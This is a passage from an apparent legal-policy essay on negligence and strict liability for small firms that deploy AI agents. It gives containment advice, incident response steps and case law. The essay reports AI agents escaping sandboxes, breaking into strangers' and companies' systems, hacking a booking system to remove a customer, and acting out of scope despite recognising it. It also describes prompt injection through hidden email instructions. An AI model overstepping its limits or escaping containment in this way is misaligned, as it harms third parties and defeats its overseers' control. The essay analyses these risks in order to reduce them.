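| Connection test before every run | No, only regular checks | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably |
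| Logs the agent cannot change | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Probably |

Where the table says "possibly," the answer would depend heavily on expert evidence about cost and on the record of the particular model.

### An accounting office with a hosted agent

Suppose an office of eight accountants uses a hosted agent to read clients' emails, extract figures from invoices and draft replies. The developer's safeguards are on, so the office is in Tier 1. The main danger is an email with hidden instructions that could lead the agent to send one client's records to someone else or a fraudulent invoice to a stranger.

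The office can remove much of that danger by giving the agent its own account, with access to one mailbox and no permission to send messages or make payments. An accountant checks the recipient and attachments before sending each draft. The agent should not be able to open links in emails because, as Heaton notes, just fetching a page can trigger a confirmation or password reset.

The supplier controls the network, so the office's main choice is which supplier to use. Heaton turns the NCSC's advice into questions for suppliers: which of the four network levels the agent uses, whose identity it acts under, what it logs and how the customer can turn it off. If a supplier cannot answer, the office should probably look for another. The office manager can spend 15 minutes a week checking the activity log for unfamiliar recipients and unusually large downloads.

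An office that did this would have a good legal defense if a new kind of attack got through, but a poor one if it had let the agent send emails by itself just to save a few clicks.

### A start-up with an open-weight coding agent

A six-person start-up downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write and test code. This is a Tier 2 run because the model can run commands and no developer is monitoring it, even though nobody asks it to attack anything. If the start-up instead used an offensive-capable model and removed its safeguards, the same job would be Tier 3.

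The agent should work on a virtual machine with a copy of the code and made-up customer data. It can get software packages from a private mirror, which is a local copy of approved packages. This is safer than allowing access to the public registries but takes more work, because the mirror needs regular updates. A separate machine should fetch those updates on a schedule, so the agent cannot use the mirror to pass requests to the internet. For access to the code, the start-up can give the agent a token that expires within hours and works on only one repository. A programmer must approve changes in that repository before they reach customers.

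A firewall pause is enough live monitoring for most of this work. If programmers keep adding exceptions to finish their jobs, the setup is failing and the start-up should build a better mirror, since an allowlist with 200 hurried additions protects very little.

Most of the 24 setup hours go into the mirror and the proxy. If the start-up cannot spare that time yet, it can run the agent with no internet access and have a programmer copy in the packages the agent needs, which is slower but almost as safe.

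### A security testing firm with relaxed safeguards

Suppose a client hires a three-person firm to test the security of a website, and the firm has approved access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions. The agent is instructed to attack, so this is Tier 3. The best arrangement is to test a copy of the website in a closed sandbox that connects only to the model. The agent would then need little live supervision, because it could not reach anything else outside the sandbox.

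A copy may not behave like the real site, and some clients will insist on testing the real one. The firm then has to let the agent reach the client's addresses. It should get those addresses in writing, ask the client to confirm on the day of the test that it still controls each one, and build the firewall list from the written list.

Even with a correct list, an agent that takes over one of the client's servers can attack other machines from there, and that traffic won't pass through the testing firm's firewall. The firm can ask the client to restrict the server's outgoing connections during the test. If the client cannot do that, the agent should pause as soon as it gains control of a machine, and a person should decide whether it continues.

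One of the three partners should be available throughout the test, with authority to stop it without calling the client first. The NCSC also encourages organizations to make agent traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that a stranger can look up. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents. The firm can do both with a properly registered address and a phone number that somebody answers during tests, because a victim may notice that the agent has strayed before the firm does.

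### What these measures cannot be expected to stop

A small deployer cannot be sure of stopping a capable agent that finds an unknown flaw in a firewall or a virtual machine. OpenAI's agents exploited such flaws in a service built by a company with far more security staff. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation because any one layer may fail, though adding layers only makes an escape less likely and cannot rule it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model separate where possible.

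The baseline also does little to prevent harm that happens within the permissions it allows. For example, an accountant may approve a convincing but fraudulent email, and a programmer may accept code with a hidden flaw.

A customer also cannot fully protect itself from security failures at its suppliers. In August 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to break into Beacon, which provides software that more than 1,000 charities and other organizations use to manage their supporters' details. ICAEW reports that Beacon held two recognized security certifications, ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus. Beacon told its customers to assume that the attackers had downloaded all the data those customers stored with it.

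Reasonable care may require a deployer to limit the damage from these events by keeping valuable data away from the agent and stopping the agent quickly once something looks wrong. It does not require the deployer to prevent all of them.

### After the agent has reached a stranger

#### Stop the agent and keep the evidence

The deployer should first block the agent's network access, then cancel its model key and revoke its credentials. It should suspend the machine instead of deleting it, since deleting it would destroy evidence. A firm that uses disposable machines also needs to turn off automatic deletion. Stopping the agent does not stop anything it has already left elsewhere, such as a malicious package or a script on the victim's server.

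The victim needs evidence to know what to repair, and it may also be needed in a later lawsuit. American law requires a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects litigation, and a deployer that knows its agent has damaged a stranger's files should expect litigation. In federal court, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge can let the jury assume that the lost records were unfavorable to that party.

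Nobody should go back into the outside system to inspect or repair it, even with good intentions. Even if the agent entered by mistake, a programmer who logs in afterward does so knowingly and may break anti-hacking law. It is better to work with the system's operator, as AISI did with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

#### Tell the people affected

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the original conduct was not careless. This duty would clearly apply to an organization whose agent had changed a pump's settings. It is less certain to apply when only data is at risk, because courts disagree about whether data is property. A court could still treat a failure to warn as a new act of carelessness if a prompt warning would have prevented further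 loss. If the dental-software company had read its log on Monday and said nothing, and the wholesaler had then spent the week shipping parts from a corrupted table of orders, the company would have trouble arguing that it was at fault only for the weekend's damage.

The deployer should warn the affected organization as soon as it can identify it, preferably within hours. If the machine's owner is unknown, the company hosting it can usually pass the warning on. The warning should include the times, the addresses the agent used, what it read, changed or left behind, and which passwords need replacing. If the deployer does not know the full extent, it should say so and advise the victim to assume the worst, as Beacon did.

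A small firm will worry that warning the victim amounts to admitting fault, but it can report the facts without discussing blame. It should call its lawyer and insurer the same day, because its policy may require prompt notice. It should not hold back the technical details while the lawyers agree on wording, since the victim may still be losing data.

Data-breach laws may require further notices. They generally require the organization that held people's information to notify them. Here that is usually the victim, which cannot notify anyone until it learns of the break-in. If the agent copied personal data back to the deployer, the deployer's lawyer should check whether the deployer must also give notice. The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also include notifying the government.

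The same agencies tell organizations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's restart in July failed within a day. A small deployer should restart only after it has found the route the agent took, closed it, and retried it from inside the sandbox.

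## Judging a case after an incident

Suppose the wholesaler sues the dental-software company for its $60,000, and the court does not dismiss the claim at the start under the economic loss rule. The two sides then exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. Most such cases settle. If this one doesn't, it will probably go to a jury.

### Choosing a precaution and proving it would have worked

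The wholesaler's lawyer needs to identify a precaution that the company didn't take, that was reasonable before the run, and that would probably have prevented the loss. Most people would agree that the company could have told the agent to attack only the company's own software, but that instruction might not have stopped the agent. A programmer watching the screen all weekend might have stopped it, but a jury could think that too much to ask of a firm with two programmers. The lawyer's best choice is the default-deny list, because it was cheap and would almost certainly have worked.

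To show that the list was reasonable beforehand, the lawyer needs evidence from before that weekend, such as the cloud provider's firewall instructions or reports of earlier incidents. The jury will already know how the weekend ended. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. A note written that Friday, listing what the agent could reach and why that seemed safe, would help the company if the reasoning was sound.

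To prove causation, the victim must usually show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The wholesaler recovers in full if the precaution had a 51% chance of preventing the loss, and nothing if it had a 49% chance. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but they rarely extend this beyond medicine. A victim can therefore show that a precaution was worth its cost under the Hand formula and still lose the case. Suppose a monitor stops 40% of break-ins and prevents far more harm than it costs. A firm without it is negligent, but a victim who can cite only the 40% figure has not shown that the monitor would have stopped this break-in. The victim needs more specific evidence, such as a log showing that the agent spent 40 minutes inside the server before it overwrote anything.

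An expert can sometimes rerun the events with the precaution added to test whether it would have prevented the harm. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 only 40% of the time when it came three turns before the harmful action. A claimant who argued only that the organization should have given a reminder at the start of a weekend-long run would probably lose on that evidence. Replays require the exact model and a full record of the run, and the developer may have withdrawn the model before trial.

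### When the logs are missing

If the company kept no log, the wholesaler's own server may still have recorded the agent's commands, the cloud provider may have traffic records, and the developer of a hosted model may have kept the requests. Many such records expire quickly, so the lawyer should write to everyone who might hold them and ask them to keep them. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, fifteen state attorneys general directed OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, including its agents' use of other accounts or services.

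Federal courts treat the careless loss of electronic records more leniently than deliberate destruction. If a party expected a lawsuit and carelessly failed to take reasonable steps to save its records, the judge can only make up for the disadvantage to the other side, for example by letting the jury hear how the records disappeared. A firm that never kept a log usually hasn't lost or destroyed one, so the rules seem to reward the least careful firms.

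The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. The court required the motel's owners to prove that a lifeguard would have made no difference, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The wholesaler could argue the same about live monitoring, which both stops harm and records it. The wholesaler's argument is weaker, since the motel had violated a safety statute and no statute required the software company to monitor its agent.

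### Later fixes and internal policies

The week after the break-in, the software company closes its agent's connection, which takes an afternoon. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, and similar rules in most states, the wholesaler cannot use this later fix to prove negligence. The rule exists partly so that firms won't delay repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. But a judge can admit the fix for another purpose, so if the company's witness testifies that there was no practical way to restrict the agent, the wholesaler may use the fix to dispute that testimony.

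The protection is limited. Many federal courts exclude evidence of the fix but admit the investigation that led to it, so the jury may see an internal report on what went wrong. Most also admit evidence of what other organizations changed, so the wholesaler might be able to use the practices that Anthropic published in August 2026 to show that a closed sandbox is feasible.

The rule also covers only measures that a defendant takes after the harm. OpenAI repaired its package service and restarted its tests on July 7, four days before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. In a suit over that break-in, the rule would not exclude evidence of the repair, which a claimant could use to show that OpenAI knew about the problem.

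A policy that the company rewrites after the accident counts as a later fix. Courts are divided on admitting policies that existed before the accident, but claimants will try to use them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies."

### Inferring negligence from the event

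Sometimes the event itself is enough evidence of carelessness for a case to go to a jury. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not explain how it had happened, but he won because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In most states the jury may draw the inference but does not have to.

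Ramakrishnan sets out two versions of res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the type of accident. The older version requires that the defendant had "exclusive control" of the thing that caused the injury. This is hard to apply to AI agents because the deployer controls the connection, the developer controls a hosted model, and a cloud provider controls the machine. The newer version, from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, applies when this type of accident ordinarily happens because a class of actors that includes the defendant was negligent. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that without examining the car's data.

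A rare accident is not necessarily caused by negligence. The newer version depends on how many of these accidents involve carelessness, which may differ between kinds of agents. All run counts and break-in rates in the following table are invented.

| Kind of run | Careful runs and break-ins | Careless runs and break-ins | Share of break-ins from careless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with orders to attack | 8,000 runs at 1 in 20,000, or 0.4 break-ins | 2,000 runs at 1 in 500, or 4 break-ins | 91% |
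| Office agent | 900,000 runs at 1 in a million, or 0.9 break-ins | 100,000 runs at 5 in a million, or 0.5 break-ins | 36% |

With figures like these, a court could fairly let a jury infer that a firm was careless if its attacking agent broke into a stranger's server, but it should not allow the same inference against a florist whose agent did so. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the contrast seems plausible. The doctrine allowing this inference matters most when the logs are gone, since surviving logs may show directly that the connection was open.

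A victim who cannot tell which of several organizations was at fault might cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with a hurt shoulder, and the California Supreme Court called on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. Courts have rarely extended that decision far beyond medicine. The wholesaler was never in anybody's care, so the case is a weak precedent here.

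#### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI models. If a claimant proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claim reaches the jury, which may find the developer negligent without expert testimony or other further evidence of breach. Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define such a malfunction. One covers behavior that closely resembles human conduct and would be a serious wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. The other covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. Many states already have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

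The proposal addresses a shortage of independent experts. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and many outside specialists used to work for them and may still own their shares or depend on them for access. These problems mostly don't arise when the defendant is a small deployer, because any competent security consultant can explain to a jury that, for example, a firewall was missing.

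Extending the rule to deployers could also blame the wrong party. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That would be a malfunction under either definition, but it is poor evidence that the man was careless, because the flaw came from training that he did not do and could not inspect.

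The case for applying the rule is stronger when a deployer retrained the model or removed its safeguards, because that deployer helped create the behavior. For other deployers, ordinary res ipsa seems sufficient. The dental-software company's agent may not have malfunctioned, since it did what its instructions described, but to the wholesaler's server instead of the company's software.

### Blaming the agent under California's AB 316

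Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without anyone telling it to. California has settled part of the question. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Because the section includes the word "used," it covers the dental-software company as well as OpenAI.

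The statute removes one defense but creates no new liability, so the wholesaler would still have to prove breach. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments in September 2025 clarified its effect on defenses and evidence. Mondaq's legal commentary *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted."

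Parties will argue over where the boundary lies. The software company could not defend itself by saying that the agent, and not the company, attacked the wholesaler, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent following an address in an old configuration file. Much of the same evidence supports both arguments, so a judge might admit the evidence but limit what the jury may use it for. Outside California the result will often be similar, because an agent has no legal responsibility that could replace the deployer's.

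### Hijackers, defective models and weak passwords

If an outsider hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the deployer may blame the outsider. A third party's crime sometimes breaks the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made a precaution necessary. A firm that lets an agent pay any invoice it receives will struggle to argue that a fraudulent invoice was unforeseeable. The defense is stronger if the firm had restricted the agent's permissions. Some states let the jury assign part of the fault to the hijacker, who will probably never pay. To protect the victim, a firm that negligently failed to guard against that specific risk would also be responsible for the hijacker's share under the Restatement.

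The defense that the model was defective is more promising for some deployers than for others. A loss can have several causes, so if the wholesaler's loss required both a flaw in the model and an open connection, the flaw doesn't excuse the company that left the connection open. The accounting office whose hosted agent malfunctioned despite narrow permissions is in a much better position, because it may have done nothing careless. A firm that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model is in a worse position, and it may also struggle to recover anything from a foreign developer that gave the model away and disclaimed liability in the license.

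The victim's own carelessness usually reduces its damages. In California, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves, according to a summary by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. A wholesaler that was 20% at fault would recover $48,000 of its $60,000. Most states also reduce damages but bar the claim if the victim's share of the fault is too high, which means 50% or more in some states and more than 50% in others. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still generally bar claims by victims who were at fault at all.

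The deployer has to prove that the victim's weak security contributed to the harm. If the agent would have broken into a well-maintained server anyway, the wholesaler's unpatched page was not a cause of the break-in. As agents improve, deployers will find it harder to blame a break-in on the victim's security. A firm that ran GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off would have trouble blaming a victim's old software, because the model broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Missing backups should be judged separately because they affect how much was lost once the agent was inside.

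### Dividing the fault

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows how a jury could divide fault, because either company could have checked the internet connection before the tests began. Suppose the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked had lost $200,000 and sued. The loss and the percentages in the table are invented, and no court has made such findings.

| Party and role | Possible fault | Share | Amount |
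|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as developer | Trained a model that treated a real website as part of an exercise | 10% | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, as deployer | Ran the tests without checking the connection, watching live or reading the logs closely | 45% | $90,000 |
| Irregular, as testing vendor | Supplied an exercise with an open connection and a target named almost like a real company | 35% | $70,000 |
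| The victim | Left an easy way in | 10% | $20,000 |

Anthropic's total is 55%, and most of it is for running the tests. Another jury might give Irregular the larger share, particularly if Irregular had promised that the machines were offline. Lior told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

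The division matters most if one party cannot pay. Suppose Irregular had no money. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim would collect $110,000 from Anthropic. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect $180,000 from Anthropic, which could then try to recover Irregular's share. Some states spread the missing share among the remaining parties, including the victim. Anthropic and the victim would then split Irregular's $70,000 55 to 10, so Anthropic would pay about $169,000 in total. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, which make up most of the harm in these cases.

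Suppose the deployer was a three-person consultancy instead of Anthropic and had relied on the vendor's written assurance that the machines were offline. A jury might reduce the deployer's share to 30% and raise the vendor's to 50%. In California the victim could still demand the full $180,000 from the consultancy if the others did not pay.

A small firm usually faces less risk of liability if it hires a vendor to run the whole test, because people who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. There are exceptions for unusually dangerous work and for careless hiring, and a court might treat an attacking agent as dangerous enough for the first exception.

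### Moving the cost by contract and insurance

A contract can determine who finally pays, but it cannot reduce the damages owed to someone who never signed it. Suppose Irregular had agreed to reimburse (indemnify) Anthropic for mistakes in the test environment. The victim could still collect from Anthropic, which would then ask Irregular for the money. If the contract limited Irregular's liability to $25,000, Anthropic would bear the rest.

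Small deployers often have to accept a supplier's standard terms, which commonly limit what the supplier owes the customer and may require the customer to reimburse the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use. A twenty-person firm could therefore pay part of the developer's share as well as its own. Before it starts an attacking agent, the firm should read those clauses and check whether its insurer covers a promise to reimburse the supplier. A contract with a testing vendor should also specify who checks the internet connection before each run.

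Insurance also changes who pays without changing what counts as reasonable care. A policy with a $50,000 limit covers part of the wholesaler's $60,000 loss, and the software company owes the rest. If the policy excludes AI claims, the company owes all of it.

Even large developers cannot be sure who will bear the costs of an incident. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

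### The pending lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no organization whose systems were entered by agents in that year's incidents appears to have brought a negligence claim to judgment. Three lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court concern agent attacks, but none is a negligence claim for damages, and none appears to have produced a ruling on the merits.

#### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is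 also seeking civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the case reaches trial, evidence about those events could help later claimants prove what developers knew and which controls were feasible.

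The OpenAI case would not establish what a twenty-person company has to do. Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's public promises about safety, and a small deployer may have made none. A mistake made over a single weekend is also much harder to call a public nuisance than a continuing program of tests. A judge usually decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so the case may not show what a jury would consider reasonable care.

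#### The private suit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST is using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a California statute against knowingly accessing computers without permission. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. It wants injunctions and attorneys' fees, but no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit."

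LASST was not the victim, so it has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organization did not spend the time on the lawsuit. OpenAI could still dispute whether these briefings qualify.

The word "knowingly" could matter more to small deployers. AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming an autonomous agent, but it does not establish that the defendant knew what the agent was doing. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also cites reasoning in which some agents recognized that their conduct was out of scope. If a court treated an agent's reasoning as its deployer's knowledge, a firm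 could violate the statute even if none of its employees knew what the agent was doing.

The statute lets a computer's owner sue for losses, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. A broad ruling could therefore let victims in California avoid the economic loss rule. A narrow ruling, based on warnings that OpenAI's staff received, would leave the dental-software company mostly unaffected.

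#### The complaint against five AI groups

Four nonprofit organizations, including Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from the week of November 10, alleges that the defendants are developing systems they cannot reliably control, and it seeks an injunction. Besides Hugging Face, its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

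The complaint also cites a statement in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. That is a reason to prevent catastrophes, but it is little evidence of whether a small firm can insure against a $60,000 loss.

This case is the least likely of the three to clarify a deployer's duties, because it is about whether and how the largest companies may build their systems. An injunction could still affect small deployers by delaying new models or restricting access to them, but it would not recall open-weight models that those deployers have already downloaded.

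## Choosing between negligence and stricter rules

The dental-software company was careless, so it would have to pay under almost any rule. The choice of rule matters more when the organization was careful. Suppose the three-person security testing firm puts a copy of a client's website in a closed sandbox, tests the connection before the run and keeps a partner available. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the virtual machine, escapes and overwrites the wholesaler's orders within minutes. The wholesaler bears its own $60,000 loss under negligence law, but the testing firm pays under strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care.

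In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Hawthorne wrote that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and users of agents must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. That is a fair question, but remaining risk alone is not enough reason to abandon negligence. Careful drivers sometimes kill people, and American courts still usually ask whether the driver was careless.

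### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts reserve strict liability for a few kinds of activity, such as blasting with dynamite. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The judge decides whether an activity qualifies, so a deployer would usually learn which rule applies before a jury heard the case.

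#### The risk that remains after reasonable care

Posner applied similar reasoning, under an earlier version of the test, in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). A tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago, and the cleanup cost about $981,000. Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable. He reasoned that negligence law was adequate because carelessness had probably caused the leak and ordinary care could have prevented it.

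By that reasoning, the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for strict liability, because each organization later named precautions it had not taken. They show how dangerous a badly contained agent is, but nobody seems to have measured how often an agent escapes from a well-run sandbox.

The answer probably differs between kinds of work. Testing a copy of a website in a closed sandbox leaves little danger, but testing the live site leaves more. An unfiltered agent attacking a live system might therefore meet the first condition, while a florist's email agent clearly would not.

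"Everyone" includes potential victims. If the wholesaler could protect itself by patching an administration page, less risk remains after everyone has been careful. This argument helps deployers less as agents get better at breaking into well-secured networks.

The physical harm requirement is a bigger obstacle for the wholesaler. Physical harm covers injuries to people and damage to land or tangible objects, but not damage to a table of orders. Section 20 would be much more useful to someone injured when an agent opened a valve at a water plant.

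#### Common use

Driving fails the second condition because so many people do it. For AI agents, the result depends on how the judge describes the activity. "Running an AI agent" is already common in business, while "telling an unfiltered agent to break into software" is still unusual.

*Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp.* (1991) supports the narrower description. A shell at a Fourth of July fireworks show exploded near the crowd and injured two spectators. The Washington Supreme Court held the display company strictly liable, partly because few people put on public fireworks displays, even though many people watch them.

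If small software companies start testing every release with an attacking agent, the practice will become common, and the second condition, that the activity be uncommon, will be harder to meet just when attacks on the wrong machines are increasing. Exempting common activities from the stricter rule makes some sense for driving, where most people both create the risk and share the benefit, but less sense when the victim is a parts wholesaler that has never run an attacking agent.

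### Porcaro's case for strict liability

Porcaro (2026), who teaches at Duke Law School, wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* soon after the Hugging Face attack became public. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous.) Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that their safeguards are imperfect. Porcaro argues from this that some risk to other people's systems remains whatever precautions anyone takes, as it does with dynamite or nuclear waste.

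He sees two practical advantages. Judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required, and the prospect of large payments would push companies to develop better safeguards instead of leaving the public with the cost.

The first advantage is real for a claim about how a laboratory trained its model, but smaller for a claim against a twenty-person deployer, where the main issue may be whether a firewall was closed. Porcaro's argument also relies on a lower standard than section 20's, because a risk that nobody can remove entirely may still be small. His main example is OpenAI's July test, which he describes as having few safeguards, so it provides little evidence about the risk that remains after reasonable care.

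Porcaro acknowledges that the traditional doctrine concerns physical harm, but thinks courts could extend it, particularly where an attack on a computer has physical effects. State legislatures could also write the rule themselves.

His proposal would apply to small deployers and might make a hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. In practice, a large provider would insure its small customers. The provider would probably raise prices, require customers by contract to reimburse it, or turn away risky customers.

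This works badly for open-weight models. A firm that runs one on its own computer has no hosting provider, so a victim could collect only from the firm. It is unclear whether a company that only rents a computer to the firm would count as a host.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Strict liability could also come from employment law. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that this suits AI agents because they have no money of their own. Employers can escape liability when an employee goes off on personal business, but Lior thinks an agent has none that could trigger this exception. She would hold liable whoever had the most control over the agent and, if there were several such parties, would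 make them jointly and severally liable.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, according to TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would apply the employment doctrine more selectively, using it along with strict product liability for "autonomous drift," in which the agent itself departs from what the user chose. If the user treats the agent purely as a tool, ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply.

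Employers are liable for an employee's actions only when the employee has committed a tort, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break. To apply the same rule to agents, a court could ask whether a person who did the same things would be liable. A person who broke out of a test environment and overwrote a stranger's records almost certainly would be, so the testing firm would have to pay even though it had been careful.

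### Shavell on how often people take a risk

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives a rigorous argument for strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes every precaution the courts demand pays nothing for the harm that still happens, so it has a reason to run its agent carefully but not to run it less often. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the remaining harm, so it counts that harm as a cost of each run.

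The invented software firm makes 2,000 runs a year. At the highest rate of harm in the earlier table, each run costs strangers about $13 on average, even with both egress control and live monitoring. If 500 of the runs are routine repeats, each worth $5 to the firm after its own expenses, the firm gains $2,500 from them and strangers lose about $6,600. A careful firm would make those runs under negligence but drop them under strict liability.

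A court could in theory find that starting a particular run was itself negligent. To do that consistently, it would have to know what each run was worth, and courts rarely try to find out. The problem may be worse for agents than for most dangerous activities, because an extra run costs little and a short script can start one every night.

Strict liability can also reduce activity too much. If each repeat is worth another $20 to dental patients because it might find a flaw that exposes their records, stopping the repeats does more harm than good. The firm would still stop, since patients do not pay it for the extra safety. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people.

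### The case for negligence

Under negligence, a firm that adopts the known precautions avoids liability. This can matter most for firms with little to lose, such as the earlier hypothetical firm with $20,000 in assets, which buys egress control if that is all negligence law requires.

Under strict liability, the same firm would take no precautions, leaving strangers less safe than under negligence. Egress control costs $1,500 and still leaves a 4% chance of losing the $20,000, so the firm's expected cost would be $2,300 with it and $2,000 with no precautions.

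How the two rules compare depends on the firm's assets. Under strict liability, a firm buys egress control only if it has more than $25,000, and adds live monitoring only if it has about $217,000. If negligence law required both precautions, the firm would add live monitoring at $162,500. A firm that can pay for all the harm buys both under either rule.

Small users would also find strict liability harder to bear. A single claim could close an eight-person accounting office that had done everything right, and the office has no influence over how the developer trained its model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) addresses a similar dispute over small developers, responding to Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil worries that blocking state law would leave a regulatory vacuum. That concern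 is reasonable and can justify having liability, but it doesn't show that liability should be strict.

Insurance could reduce the burden if small firms could buy it. Lior expects insurers to set accurate premiums and help customers prevent losses once insurers have enough data. They do not yet have that data, and strict liability would require them to price accidents by careful firms, which are the least understood.

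Negligence also gives careful firms a better reason to keep records. A firm can use its logs to show that the firewall was closed and that someone responded to an alert. Under strict liability, that evidence would not protect the firm from liability, and it could help the victim prove that the firm's agent caused the damage. Ramakrishnan worries that tort liability of any kind discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Strict liability would probably make this problem worse for small deployers.

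On balance, negligence seems better than stricter rules for most small deployers. The exception might be a firm that uses agents with relaxed safeguards to attack live systems for clients. Such a firm chooses to create an unusual danger, can include the expected harm in its fees, and can judge better than an ordinary deployer, such as a florist, whether another run is worthwhile.

### Three middle positions

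ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) recommends studying how to combine several approaches to liability for autonomous AI. For small deployers, the possible combinations differ mainly when the firm was careful, or when it was careless but has no money.

| Rule | Who bears the loss if the small firm was careful? | Who bears it if the firm was careless but cannot pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence for everyone | The victim, unless another party was careless | The victim, unless another careless party can pay |
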